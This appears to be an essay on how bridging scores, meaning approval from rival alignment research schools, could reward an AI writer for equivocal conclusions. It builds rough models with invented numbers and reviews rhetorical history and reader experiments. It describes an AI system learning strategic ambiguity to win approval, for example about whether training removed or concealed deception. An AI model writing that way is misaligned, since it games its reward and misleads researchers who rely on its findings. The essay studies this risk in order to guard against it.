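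Suppose the two states are that training removed the disposition to deceive and that training concealed it. With the approval rates from the running example, a writer addressing only School A gains 0.7 by reporting removal, whichever state is true, so v₁ is 0.7 and v₂ is −0.7. With School B the signs are reversed. Both sums are zero, so a writer addressing both schools publicly gains nothing by choosing the wrong partisan claim. Farrell and Gibbons add the gains from the two listeners, while a bridging score takes the minimum or the product, but the two partisan versions tie under those formulas too. Mutual discipline therefore fairly describes what a bridging score does well.

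The speaker can also reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two employees competing for one promotion. The boss knows who will get it and wants both to stay. Suppose that, compared with leaving, staying is worth 3 more to an employee who is promoted and 1 less to one who isn't. Each will stay if she thinks her chance of promotion is above one in four. If both chances are above that level, silence keeps both employees, while an honest announcement would lose one. The boss does best by "remaining inscrutable", even if both employees would have believed the truth.

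Farrell and Gibbons call such a situation incoherent, because the listeners, left to themselves, act as though different states were true. The two schools are in the same position, since without decisive evidence each keeps to its own view. (The two employees share one estimate of the odds and differ in which mistake would hurt them, whereas the schools differ in their estimates, but the speaker has the same reason to stay silent.)

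Two assumptions fit less well. Research is not pure cheap talk, since raters can inspect data and code. In the running example, however, the data do not distinguish removal from concealment, so the disputed part of the conclusion remains unverifiable. The assumption of rationality is a more serious problem. In the model, both employees know that the boss has told them nothing. A rater who realised that a paper contained no information about the dispute would have no reason to approve it for confirming the right side.

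### Voters who lean towards their own view

*Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition* (Jensen, 2007) relaxes that assumption. In its model, voters like or dislike a candidate for reasons unrelated to policy. When a candidate announces a range of policies, voters who like him expect a policy from the end closest to their own views, and voters who dislike him expect one from the far end. Voters never expect a policy outside the range, so a definite position leaves no room for such projection. A range is vague rather than open to distinct readings, but voters could lean towards one of two distinct readings in the same way.

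A small example shows how this can outweigh a dislike of risk. Two voters both have an ideal policy of 1, and each voter's loss is the square of the distance between the enacted policy and 1. The opponent stands at 0, which would give each of them a loss of 1. The candidate announces a range from −0.3 to 0.3. The first voter is neutral and thinks every policy in the range is equally likely, so this voter expects a loss of 1.03 from the candidate and prefers the opponent. The second voter likes the candidate, sees a 20% chance that he will enact 0.3, and otherwise judges the range as the neutral voter does. This voter expects a loss of about 0.92 and prefers the candidate.

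Jensen proves that a candidate whom a majority like can always use a narrow enough range of policies to beat an opponent at the median, however much voters dislike risk. If nobody dislikes the candidate, a tiny group of admirers is enough. Beating every opposing position is harder. In one of his examples, with squared distances, admirers must put more than about 43% of the probability on the policy they like best, even though a majority like the candidate, nobody dislikes him and nobody likes the opponent.

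This is the election model closest to the bridging case, since voters with different views can each read the same words as nearer to their own. But an unsigned paper by an AI system gives raters no favorite author to lean towards, so they would have to lean towards their own theory instead. Jensen also concedes that studies have not clearly established projection among voters, partly because people may like a candidate for already agreeing with them.

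### How many friendly readers an equivocal sentence needs

No published model seems to cover a writer who needs approval from two research schools. The running example can serve as a rough one, with numbers that are again invented for illustration. Let h be the share of raters in each school who adopt the friendly reading of the equivocal sentence, the one that agrees with their own view. They approve at a rate of 0.9, as they would if the sentence stated that view outright. The others adopt the unfriendly reading and approve at 0.2. Approval in each school is then

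0.9h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.2 + 0.7h

Both schools approve at this rate, so it is also the minimum. The partisan versions score 0.2, so the equivocal sentence beats both for any h above 0. To beat the open version, it needs

0.2 + 0.7h > 0.6

which means that h has to exceed 4/7, or about 57%. The 0.8 in the earlier table corresponds to an h of 6/7. If 85% of each school approved of the open version, h would have to exceed 13/14, and if more than 90% did, no value of h would be enough.

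The two schools may not be equally friendly. If h is 0.9 in School A and 0.5 in School B, the equivocal sentence gets approval rates of 0.83 and 0.55. The open version does better if the developer compares the lower of each version's two rates. A developer who multiplied the rates would keep the equivocal sentence, because its product is about 0.46, against 0.36 for the open version.

Some raters will notice both readings. Let n be their share in each school, and suppose that they approve at only 0.1 because they regard the sentence as evasive. If h is 6/7 among the rest, approval becomes

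0.8(1 − n) + 0.1n = 0.8 − 0.7n

The advantage over the open version ends when n exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. With other values of n, the equivocal sentence needs a different share of friendly readers among those who notice nothing:

| Share who notice both readings (n) | Friendly share needed among the rest (h) |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 57% |
| 10% | more than 65% |
| 20% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 88% |
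| 37.5% or more | impossible |

With the minimum, the open version can win even if readers in only one school notice. If 30% of School B notice and nobody in School A does, School B's approval falls to 0.59 and the open version wins. With the product, half of School B would have to notice.

These thresholds apply only if the developer can choose an open draft. If the AI system produces only partisan and equivocal conclusions, the equivocal one remains the better choice until n exceeds 6/7. Better readers would then help little until the developer also got the system to write honest open conclusions.

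The result also depends on what people do when they notice. Raters who see both readings might admire the sentence as diplomatic and approve at 0.6. Approval would then be 0.8 − 0.2n, which stays above 0.6 unless every rater notices. A developer would therefore have to instruct raters to mark down hidden ambiguity as well as train them to spot it. Letting them talk before they vote might help too. If each of ten raters has a 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is

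1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and that rater could point out the second reading to the others.

Neither these models nor votes alone can determine the real values of h and n. Approval of 0.66 in both schools could mean that nobody noticed the ambiguity and about two thirds took the friendly reading, or that 20% noticed and 86% of the rest took it. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to ask raters what they thought the sentence meant. Experiments on readers give some idea of h, and data from deliberation platforms give some evidence about the combined effect. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports no significant link between ambiguity and cross-group approval in four Polis datasets, which would fit a low h, a high n or both. But people wrote those statements, whereas training a model on a bridging score would favor phrases with a high h and a low n. Values measured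 on ordinary text could therefore understate the problem.

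## Scientific texts that opposed readers each claimed

The closest human precedent for an ambiguous text that pleases rival experts comes from the history of biology. In *Shaping Science with Rhetoric*, the rhetoric scholar Leah Ceccarelli (2001) studies three famous books written to get hostile groups of scholars to work together. She compares each book's wording with the reviews and scientific papers that followed it, and argues that two of the books succeeded partly because opposed readers could each find their own view in the same sentences. Unlike the voters in the formal models, these readers were real experts, and many wrote down what they thought.

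### Geneticists and naturalists

In the early twentieth century, two groups of biologists studied evolution and largely distrusted each other. Geneticists bred organisms in the laboratory and followed individual genes, while naturalists collected and classified wild species and thought about natural selection on a large scale. Naturalists dismissed the geneticists' mutants as laboratory freaks that would soon die out in the wild, and geneticists replied that naturalists had no adequate account of what caused evolutionary change. As late as 1936, some authors called the gap unbridgeable. By then a few mathematically minded biologists had worked out how genes and natural selection fit together, but as John Lyne points out in a review of *Shaping Science with Rhetoric*, their work had not reached some of the scientists who would have to accept it.

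Theodosius Dobzhansky started out in Russia as a specialist on beetles, then spent nearly ten years in an American genetics laboratory. Lyne counts him among the few scientists of the 1930s whom both naturalists and geneticists found credible. In *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937), he called on the two groups to cooperate. Ceccarelli argued in a 1995 article that Dobzhansky worked both groups' professional goals into that call, so that each took it as implicit support for its own methods. Geneticists could conclude that naturalists should finally learn genetics, and naturalists that geneticists should finally study wild populations.

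Dobzhansky also borrowed the adaptive landscape from the geneticist Sewall Wright. It is a map on which height stands for how well a combination of genes equips an organism to survive, and Dobzhansky imagined each species on its own peak, with valleys in between. Ceccarelli thinks this picture changed how both geneticists and naturalists thought. Geneticists who thought about gene frequencies would now imagine populations moving about in space, and naturalists who thought about populations in their habitats would imagine gene frequencies changing. She calls this a conceptual chiasmus, after the figure of speech that repeats words in reverse order, because each group takes up the other's way of thinking. George Gopen found this passage convincing in his 2002 review in *American Scientist*.

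Gopen contrasts chiasmus with what she calls a polysemous textual construction, a single wording that means different things to different communities. She says such a wording "merely appears to solve" the problem. A text of either kind could get a high bridging score. After reading a chiasmus, however, the two groups would agree more than before about what the text meant, while a polysemous text would leave them as far apart as before.

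The two devices are not completely distinct, because the landscape was itself ambiguous. Pigliucci (2012), in *Landscapes, surfaces, and morphospaces*, notes that Wright's original paper contained diagrams that cannot refer to the same concept, although the landscape metaphor is among the longest-lasting in biology.

To show how the book affected its readers, Ceccarelli used 1938 reviews from journals for ecologists, ornithologists and other specialists, later scientific papers, and the recollections of well-known biologists who said it had influenced them and their colleagues. Lyne observes that the book had this influence without offering new scientific evidence in the usual sense, so something else must explain it. Ambiguity is one possible explanation, but a simpler one is that Dobzhansky clearly explained a difficult theory to people who had not followed the mathematics. Ceccarelli includes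 this in her own account, under the heading "Simplifying Theory".

Whatever the cause, biologists did come together. The historian Smocovitis (2006) describes Dobzhansky's book as the first and most important of those that laid the groundwork for the evolutionary synthesis, which joined genetics to Darwin's theory of natural selection. An ambiguous text can therefore have great scientific value, and a filter that rejected every text with an ambiguous sentence might have rejected this book. But the ambiguous part was a call to do research, where ambiguity is more tolerable than in a finding. Biologists who answered it had to work out what cooperation meant in practice, and Dobzhansky himself studied the genetics of wild fruit flies for decades afterward.

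### "Other laws of physics"

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger faced a sharper disagreement in *What Is Life?* (1944), which helped to start molecular biology by persuading physicists and biologists to take each other seriously. Reductionists thought physics would eventually explain life, and antireductionists thought it could not. Schrödinger wrote that living matter obeys the known laws of physics but probably also involves undiscovered "other laws of physics", which would one day be just as much a part of the science.

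A reductionist could take this to mean that life is physics after all, while an antireductionist could conclude that the physics known at the time was not enough. In *A masterpiece in a new genre* (1994), Ceccarelli calls the technique "productive ambiguity at a key point of collision".

Schrödinger's sentence is better than the equivocal one about the limits of training, because he openly said that the laws were unknown. But he did not say there what observation would reveal them, so the sentence would still fail the third of the three questions that separate an honestly open conclusion from an equivocal one. It worked well as an invitation, because both readings gave physicists a reason to study living things.

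Schrödinger's prediction that living matter would turn out to involve "other laws" of physics has not come true. Molecular biologists explained heredity with ordinary chemistry, although some physicists still hope that the study of life will lead to new physics. The prediction nevertheless helped prompt valuable work by his readers. Both camps welcomed his phrase, which was a reason to expect them to work together, but it would be a mistake to treat that welcome as evidence that the other laws existed. A developer would make the same mistake by reading a bridging score as evidence for a paper's conclusion.

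### A book that angered its readers

In *Consilience* (1998), the biologist Edward O. Wilson tried to unite the natural sciences with the social sciences and humanities, and he admitted he was surprised by how much resistance he met. In *Uniting Biology and the Social Sciences*, Ceccarelli (2001) lists twenty negative reviews of the book. She compares it with *Mankind Evolving* (1962), in which Dobzhansky also urged social scientists to take genetics seriously. She lists sixteen reviews of Dobzhansky's book, all favourable.

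Ceccarelli argues that the two authors held similar scientific views. Both believed that heredity and environment produce behaviour together, and that genes shape culture while culture shapes the gene pool. They even used some of the same examples, such as people who eat similar amounts but gain different amounts of weight. If the claims were similar, the wording might explain why one book pleased its readers and the other angered them.

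Antireductionists could not read Wilson as agreeing with them. He wrote that everything from the birth of stars to social institutions was "ultimately reducible" to the laws of physics, and eight of the reviewers quoted or paraphrased that thesis. He also described cooperation between disciplines mostly in metaphors of conquest. Even his conciliatory passages favored one side. He offered common ground to people who emphasise upbringing and people who emphasise genes, but then restated their dispute as a question of how long the "genetic leash" on culture was. A sociologist who doubted that the leash existed could not accept those terms.

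According to Gopen, Ceccarelli also faults the book because Wilson used ambiguity so clumsily that he seemed two-faced. Four reviewers sensed a "softer Wilson" behind the harsh one, and all four are on Ceccarelli's list of negative reviews. This fits the rough model of two schools, in which an ambiguous sentence loses approval once enough raters notice both readings. But it is weak support, since the four reviewers had plenty of other reasons to dislike the book.

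Dobzhansky's success in 1962 is harder to explain by ambiguity. He took a definite middle position, that human evolution is neither purely biological nor simply a history of culture. He criticised both extremes, giving equal space to his objections to Leslie White, an anthropologist who explained human evolution through culture, and C. D. Darlington, a biologist who explained it through heredity. Elsewhere in the book he denied that anyone could deduce the laws of biology from chemistry and physics, which reassured social scientists that he did not want to absorb their fields.

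Seven reviewers used the word "balance", so they had clearly noticed the even treatment. An author can apparently win over two camps by criticising both in plain words, which is mildly encouraging for the open version in the running example, whose author tells each school that the test does not prove its case. But even the word "balance" could hide a disagreement. A sociologist and a geneticist might both praise Dobzhansky for describing an interaction between biology and culture, while one assumes that culture has the larger effect and the other that genes do.

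### Three types of polysemy

Ceccarelli distinguished three types of polysemy in a 1998 article. In resistive reading, the audience finds a meaning that the author did not want. A member of School B might cite the sentence "Training removed most of the disposition to deceive" as an example of how easily a model can fool its testers. In strategic ambiguity, the author deliberately gives a text more than one meaning, and groups otherwise in conflict all praise it. One of her cases is "The New South", an 1886 speech in New York by the Atlanta newspaper editor Henry Grady, which newspapers in both cities celebrated. In hermeneutic depth, the reader should consider all the meanings together, as when a war memorial honours the dead and also mourns the waste of their lives.

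A bridging score would mainly reward strategic ambiguity. Resistive readers usually dislike the author's claim, so they are unlikely to approve of the paper. Hermeneutic depth works only if each reader sees both meanings, and an author who wants raters to consider two explanations of the same data can state both.

Ceccarelli's definition of strategic ambiguity requires a plan, and it is hard to establish what Dobzhansky planned in 1937.

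### What a close reading can establish

Close reading can show how an ambiguous text might appeal to opposed readers. Ceccarelli points to particular phrases, explains what each community could take them to mean, and finds members of both communities who praised the book. Her evidence is better than an approval rate from each community, because reviewers give their reasons and often quote the passage that struck them.

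Ceccarelli's comparison cannot show that the wording caused the approval. Gopen objects that she hardly considers the authors' reputations or prose style, although both seem central to the books' reception. Both camps trusted Dobzhansky before he published. Wilson had been at the centre of a bitter controversy since *Sociobiology* (1975), so some readers probably opened *Consilience* expecting to dislike it. Ceccarelli herself suggests that balance came more easily to Dobzhansky because genetics and sociology had more equal power in the 1960s than during the Human Genome Project.

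Three famous books also cannot show how often ambiguity succeeds. Scholars study *What Is Life?* because it was influential, and they would probably not have studied a calculated ambiguity in a forgotten book from 1944. Estimating a success rate would require a sample of ambiguous and clear appeals chosen without regard to their outcomes.

Ceccarelli titles her discussion of Wilson's double meanings "Equivocation Rather Than Productive Polysemy". This distinction also risks being circular. If critics call ambiguity productive when it wins readers over and equivocation when it does not, the label cannot explain a book's reception. To avoid this, someone would have to classify the passages without knowing how readers received the books.

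Some of these problems would be smaller with an AI writer. An unsigned paper has no famous author, so raters would have little besides the text to judge, and any approval they give would more likely be due to the wording. A developer could also have the system write many conclusions, then count how many are ambiguous and how many of those win approval. However, reviewers of Dobzhansky and Wilson responded to whole books, and raters might not respond the same way to the closing sentence of a research paper.

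### Words with a technical and an everyday sense

A field's vocabulary can also be ambiguous before anyone writes a paper. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that AI's vocabulary is. They trace this ambiguity to 1955, when John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" as a provocative label to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop. Many later terms likewise combine a narrow technical sense with a broader everyday one. For example, a language model "hallucinates" when it produces a false statement or a fictitious citation, although it has no perceptions that could go wrong.

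"Introspection" ordinarily means examining one's own thoughts and feelings. Under one influential technical definition, which LaCroix and colleagues discuss, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact that a stronger model cannot work out, even with access to the first model's training data. A model could pass this test without any inner experience, but a reader who sees only the headline result will probably think of the everyday meaning.

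"Alignment" works similarly. In everyday use it suggests harmony between AI systems and human values, but in technical work researchers often reduce it to something they can train and measure. In reward modelling, for instance, they train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions as the reward. When a company announces that a new method improves alignment, a member of parliament may conclude that the system now shares human values. If a critic objects, the company can reply that it meant only the measured improvement. LaCroix and colleagues note that people in earlier AI research would have called unintended behaviour a bug, a word with no such moral overtones.

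LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". As in Shackel's motte and bailey, a speaker who is challenged can retreat to a safer position, in this case a technical definition. The speaker need not intend to deceive anyone, they argue, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the ambiguous term. Their "strategic" polysemy, unlike Ceccarelli's, could therefore arise from training an AI system on a bridging score. They also point out that people can adopt loaded terms such as "welfare reform" without knowing their history. An AI system trained on alignment papers might do the same.

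The audiences in these examples are mostly specialists on one side and the public, policymakers and investors on the other. LaCroix and colleagues quote another writer's view that such terms are harmless as long as only specialists use them. This is plausible if the specialists share one technical definition, but rival schools may not. Suppose an AI writer reports, "The method improved the model's alignment." School A takes this to mean that the model's dispositions have improved, as its behaviour shows. School B takes it to mean that the model scored higher on the usual tests, which it thinks is all "alignment" means in most papers. Raters in both schools could approve the sentence, and a researcher could ask them whether they define the word differently.

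The evidence for glosslighting consists of terms, definitions, company statements and headlines. LaCroix and colleagues show that the two senses exist and that writers move between them. One example is the 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its text leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says the method elicits reasoning. Such examples cannot show how many readers understand the terms in the broad sense. The broad sense is also not always wrong. Calling AI systems "agents" becomes less of an exaggeration as they carry out longer tasks without supervision.

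Before writing about AI, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich defended ambiguity for its social uses, much as Eisenberg defended it in organisations. In *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse*, a post on her blog Making Science Public, she recalls a 2001 paper in which she and David Clarke argued that people use double meanings to joke, persuade and strengthen their relationships. For example, someone who admits to having cold feet might be offered a pair of socks. In a follow-up post, *Polysemy, safety and epistemic risks in AI discourse*, she rejects the common assumption that listeners should settle on one meaning as fast as possible.

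Nerlich nevertheless accepts much of the criticism. She thinks ambiguity tends to be harmless among people of roughly equal standing but becomes manipulative when a powerful speaker knows both meanings and the audience does not. Equal standing may not make ambiguity harmless on a panel of alignment researchers, even though no rater has much power over the others. The joke about the socks works because both people know both meanings of "cold feet". Raters who vote alone, each aware of a different meaning, are more like someone who takes the remark literally and goes to fetch the socks.

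## Experiments on how readers fill in an ambiguous message

Experiments on ordinary readers suggest two reasons why opposed groups might both approve of an unclear message. One is projection, in which readers assume that the author agrees with them. The other is that the message contains nothing either group objects to. Both can raise a bridging score, but they leave readers with different beliefs. After projection, School A thinks the paper has confirmed removal and School B thinks it has confirmed concealment. A rater who merely found nothing to object to has learned nothing about the dispute and probably knows it. Only projection makes a conclusion equivocal, so experimenters have to ask readers what they think a message means as well as whether they like it.

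### Voters who guess where a vague candidate stands

In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) surveyed 1,001 American adults about government services, using a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease. Participants chose between a candidate at one exact point and a candidate whose position covered three neighboring points, such as one who wanted to increase services but did not say by how much. Half of the participants saw a Democrat and a Republican, and the other half saw candidates identified only by letters.

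On average, participants chose the vague candidate as often as the precise one, with or without party labels. When the precise candidate's position and the midpoint of the vague candidate's range were equally far from a participant's own view, participants chose the vague candidate 48% of the time without labels and 56% with them.

To test for projection, Tomz and Van Houweling showed each participant another vague candidate and asked which of the three positions the candidate would actually take. When the candidate belonged to the participant's own party, the average guess was 0.32 scale steps closer to the participant's view than the midpoint was, a substantial shift given that no guess could be more than one step from the midpoint. When the candidate had no party label, partisans guessed 0.06 steps further away, which is statistically indistinguishable from no shift. They were not clearly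 pessimistic about candidates of the opposing party either.

The votes followed the same pattern. Being vague gained a candidate about five percentage points among members of his own party and nothing among members of the other. When the wording allowed it, people seem to have leaned towards agreement only if they already had a reason to trust the candidate.

These guesses give a very rough idea of h, the share of raters who adopt the friendly reading. Suppose that every participant had to guess either the near end of the range or the far end. An average shift of 0.32 would then mean

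h − (1 − h) = 0.32

so h would be 66%. Without party labels it would be 47%. In the rough model of two schools, the equivocal sentence needs more than 57% to beat the open version, so it would win with a trusted label and lose without one. (The real participants could also choose the middle position, and some of them stood inside the range themselves.)

An unsigned AI paper is more like the candidate without a label, but its vocabulary might work as a label if it sounds like one school's work. A writer trained on approval from both schools might learn to sound like each. The participants also saw the whole range on their screens and knew they were guessing, while a rater who sees only one meaning in "where its limits lie" does not know there is anything to guess.

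### Agreement with someone who takes no side

Two Polish experiments in *Does it pay to avoid speaking straight about controversial issues?* (Koniak and Cwalina, 2022) show how a message can win agreement without projection. In the first, 343 supporters and opponents of a nuclear power station read a text attributed to an invented Nobel-winning physicist. Every version contained the same three arguments for the station and three against, but the physicist supported it in one, opposed it in another and reached no conclusion in the third. In the second experiment, 238 psychology students read a similar statement attributed to an invented politician about guaranteeing women a number of seats in parliament.

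Koniak and Cwalina report the average ratings in each camp. The table takes the lower of the two averages, as a bridging score would.

| Rating and scale | Author in favor | Author against | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the physicist (1–101) | 43.5 | 54.3 | 57.2 |
| Physicist's competence (1–101) | 55.4 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Agreement with the politician (1–7) | 2.39 | 3.76 | 4.63 |
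| Politician's trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.10 | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| Intention to vote for the politician (1–7) | 2.33 | 3.05 | 2.44 |

The text without a conclusion got the highest overall agreement in both experiments, though only narrowly in the first. Each camp agreed with it less than with a text on its own side, but clearly more than with a text on the other side. In the second experiment, Koniak and Cwalina also asked participants where the politician stood. When he took no side, the average answer was 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, with no detectable difference between supporters and opponents. Participants recognised that his position was ambiguous and did not imagine that he agreed with them, but he had said less that they could reject.

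The question a developer asks raters therefore matters. The undecided politician scored highest on agreement but lowest on trustworthiness, and he scored lower on voting intention than the politician who opposed guaranteed seats. Some of these differences are small, and only 62 participants in the second experiment opposed the guarantee, so the exact rankings are uncertain. Still, asking "Do you agree with this paper?" might favor a text that asking "Would you rely on this author?" would not.

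These undecided texts are more like the open version in the running example than the equivocal sentence, because they present both sides and visibly leave the question open. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that an open conclusion can win more agreement across camps than a partisan one. But Koniak and Cwalina did not compare an undecided text with one that each camp could read as confirming its own view.

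In experiments from the early 1960s, readers judged an ambiguous message to be closer to their own attitudes than a clear message they disagreed with. This is weak evidence of projection, because a message that seems moderate is closer to either camp's views than a message from the opposing side. Later researchers proposed that listeners call to mind only the interpretations they like. That would be projection, but listeners in those later studies could also have reported agreement because the message contained nothing they would reject.

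### When an unclear message backfires

*Varieties of Ambiguity* (Nasr, 2023) compared four kinds of ambiguity in survey experiments with around 22,000 people in 14 European countries. Participants evaluated one party with a precise position on European integration and one with an ambiguous position. Vague and ambivalent parties did better than parties that changed their position or only attacked their rivals. Ambivalence is probably the closest of the four to an equivocal conclusion. Nasr describes Britain's Labour Party as taking two contradictory positions at once by offering voters a choice between remaining in the European Union and leaving with a "sensible deal".

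Ambiguity helped a party when no competitor offered what the voter wanted, but hurt it when a competitor explicitly agreed with the voter. This fits the invented approval rates in the running example, where each school slightly prefers its own partisan version to the ambiguous one. Raters might therefore approve of the ambiguous draft less often if they saw it next to one that openly took their side.

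Voters may also object once they learn why a position is unclear. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, repeated the American experiment with 1,593 German voters and a left–right scale. When a diagram showed one party at a single point and the other across three, 49.5% chose the unclear party. In a separate part of the survey, Tiemann instead described the parties in words, for example saying that a party had been either left-liberal or center-right and had avoided clear positions, or that it was internally divided. Such descriptions made voters less likely to choose the party.

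The first description is closer to true ambiguity than the diagram, because it offers two distinct positions instead of a range. But it also describes the party as evasive, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the ambiguity or the evasiveness put voters off. If alignment raters react the same way, those who notice the second reading will give the paper a lower score, as assumed in the rough model.

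Real candidates may gain less from ambiguity than invented ones. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas studied Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare before the 2020 American election. It gave her little or no advantage over two rivals for the Democratic nomination, and among some participants it hurt her against one of them, Elizabeth Warren.

*Ambiguity Undermines Persuasive Effectiveness* (Keating and Fan, 2024) uses "ambiguity" to mean a lack of expert agreement or certainty, so its results apply more to open conclusions than to equivocal ones. Keating and Fan showed 591 American adults messages about face masks or a ban on semiautomatic weapons. Some messages said that experts agreed, while others used weaker phrases such as "many medical experts believe" and "can help". On seven-point scales, the weaker messages raised readers' tendency to argue back from 2.42 to 3.06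 and lowered the perceived expertise of the source from 5.35 to 4.91. A smaller experiment with 112 students found no significant differences. The larger experiment lends some support to the assumption that raters penalize candour about uncertainty, although an alignment researcher probably expects more caution from a paper than the public expects from a health poster.

Keating and Fan found little sign that the weaker messages made people more defensive about beliefs they cared about. But they cite a 2017 study by Dieckmann and colleagues in which people were more likely to interpret scientific information in line with their prior beliefs when the correct interpretation was less clear.

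### Judging a clear study by its result

The best-known experiment on biased readers of research is reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two purported studies of whether it deters crime, one supporting each side. Both camps found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and Lord and colleagues reported that the mixed evidence pushed the camps further apart. This is a different effect from filling in an ambiguous message, because everyone understood what each study had found and disagreed only about how good it was.

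Later work provides stronger support for the biased ratings than for the growing division. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. They also found polarization on capital punishment when participants reported how their own attitudes had changed. According to the 1996 paper *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, people do actually move from moderate to more extreme views after seeing mixed evidence, but infrequently.

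Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large experiments, one of which followed the 1979 procedure with nearly 700 people. They found no party or ideological group whose beliefs moved against the evidence. Each study suggesting that executions reduce crime raised liberals' belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and each study suggesting the opposite lowered it by about 0.2. For conservatives, the increase was about 0.1, which could be chance, and the decrease was about 0.5. Apparently, people can judge evidence unfairly and still change their beliefs in the direction it supports.

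Even when a study is clear, scientists judge its quality partly by whether they agree with its results. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same methods but reported different results. Reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their theoretical views. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found a similar bias among graduate students in the sciences and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. The bias was stronger in general judgments, such as overall quality, than in specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate.

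This bias would help an equivocal paper only indirectly, by lowering approval of competing drafts. It could explain why just 20% of School B approve of the claim that training removed most of the disposition to deceive, but it cannot explain why School B would take "where its limits lie" to mean concealment. A developer could ask raters to judge an experiment's methods before they see its results, which might reduce the bias that Mahoney and Koehler found, but the equivocal sentence would be just as ambiguous when raters reached the paper's conclusion.

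### Storing an unclear result as support

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, model people who interpret an unclear result according to what they already believe. These people then remember only their interpretation and later count it as clear evidence.

Their numerical example carries over to removal and concealment. One reader starts 75% confident in removal and another starts 25% confident. Each clear result doubles the odds of the explanation it favors. Of seven results, three favor removal, one favors concealment and three are unclear. If both readers ignored the unclear results, the first would end up 92% confident in removal and the second 57%, so both would think removal more likely. But the first reader stores all three unclear results as evidence of removal and reaches 99%, while the second stores them as evidence of concealment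 and falls to 14%.

The order of the results also matters. An early run of clear evidence could carry the second reader past 50%, and he would then count unclear results in favor of removal. Fryer and colleagues show that two people who see the same evidence can become permanently convinced of opposite conclusions if enough of it is unclear. Ambiguous alignment papers could therefore do harm beyond winning a vote, because each school might remember them as findings in its favor and become harder to persuade with later, clearer ones.

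Fryer and colleagues then tested the idea on more than 600 people online. Participants read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty, some of them fairly ambiguous, and rated on a 16-point scale whether each was evidence for or against a claim. The ratings shifted by 0.8 standard deviations from one extreme of prior belief to the other. This experiment is closer to the mechanism than the 1979 one because participants judged which way the evidence pointed rather than the quality of the research. The scale still combines direction with strength, so a reader who thinks a study clearly supports the other side, but only weakly, can give much the same rating as one who has misread it.

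Over half of the participants also moved further from the average belief on at least one of the two topics. This is weak evidence of polarization, because about three quarters would do so if everyone's answers drifted at random. The spread of beliefs is better evidence, and it increased significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty.

### Whether alignment experts would read differently

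Alignment researchers know the opposing view and can often predict what the other school would say about an experiment. This should help them find a second reading, which would increase n, the share of raters who notice both readings. They also tend to have firm opinions. In the American experiment, participants who were extremely sure of their own position were about nine percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate without a party label, though the margin of error just includes zero.

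Expertise can also make one reading seem obvious. A researcher who has spent years on concealed goals may read "limits" in that sense before considering any other. Even the safety researchers in the *TASTE* study sometimes misread short proposals in their own field. Training did not remove the first kind of bias in Mahoney's reviewers or Koehler's scientists, so it may not remove the second either.

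None of these experiments gave experts from rival schools a technical sentence with two incompatible meanings and asked them what it meant. There is fairly good evidence that unclear wording reduces objections, at least among the general public, but weaker evidence that it leads readers with opposing views to each see their own view confirmed. In votes on deliberation platforms, ambiguous statements have no clear advantage.

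How experts read an ambiguous conclusion could depend heavily on their working conditions. An expert who spends an afternoon reviewing one paper has time to ask what its conclusion means, but one who scores fifty drafts for a training run may not. Asking experts whether they would tolerate evasive wording would not settle whether they do. In a University of Mannheim description of his research on party statements, Lehrer says that people almost unanimously ask for clear statements, yet many respond well to the vague ones he shows them.

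## Measuring how far rival readers diverge on one claim

A developer can find out what raters took a conclusion to mean by asking each to restate it before voting, or by describing possible results of later experiments and asking which ones the conclusion allows. Both methods measure interpretive divergence, which is how far readers differ on what a text claims or implies, not whether they agree with it.

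### A word that every camp endorsed

UNESCO met a version of this problem after the Second World War, when it studied the word "democracy". Pereira (2023) describes the background in *Sérgio Buarque de Holanda e Wilson Martins nos debates sobre a democracia*. In 1943 Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had looked forward to a world family of democratic nations. By 1949, when the Brazilian historian Sérgio Buarque de Holanda wrote about his work on UNESCO's expert committee, their alliance had broken up. One camp took its idea of democracy from the American and French revolutions and the other from Marxism as the Soviet republics practised it, with further positions in between.

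The UNESCO questionnaire that led to *Democracy in a world of tensions* (1951) asked scholars how ambiguous the word "democracy" was. It also asked whether the word should cover only the way a society makes decisions or their results as well, and whether political democracy was a means to social democracy or the other way round. A simple vote would have revealed none of what these questions asked about. According to *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy*, more than a hundred scholars took part and not one expressed a negative attitude to democracy. A bridging score for the sentence "Every country should be a democracy" would have been close to its maximum, even though the two camps wanted very different governments. Unlike raters who read a new sentence about AI training, the scholars at least had reason to suspect the word, because UNESCO was asking about it.

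The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who led UNESCO's project, had been studying such cases for years. In *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, a chapter in his selected works, Naess (2005) imagines that a person P utters a sentence and another, Q, answers "certainly". Q accepts whatever Q believes P means. If P meant something else, they agree on the sentence but not on its meaning.

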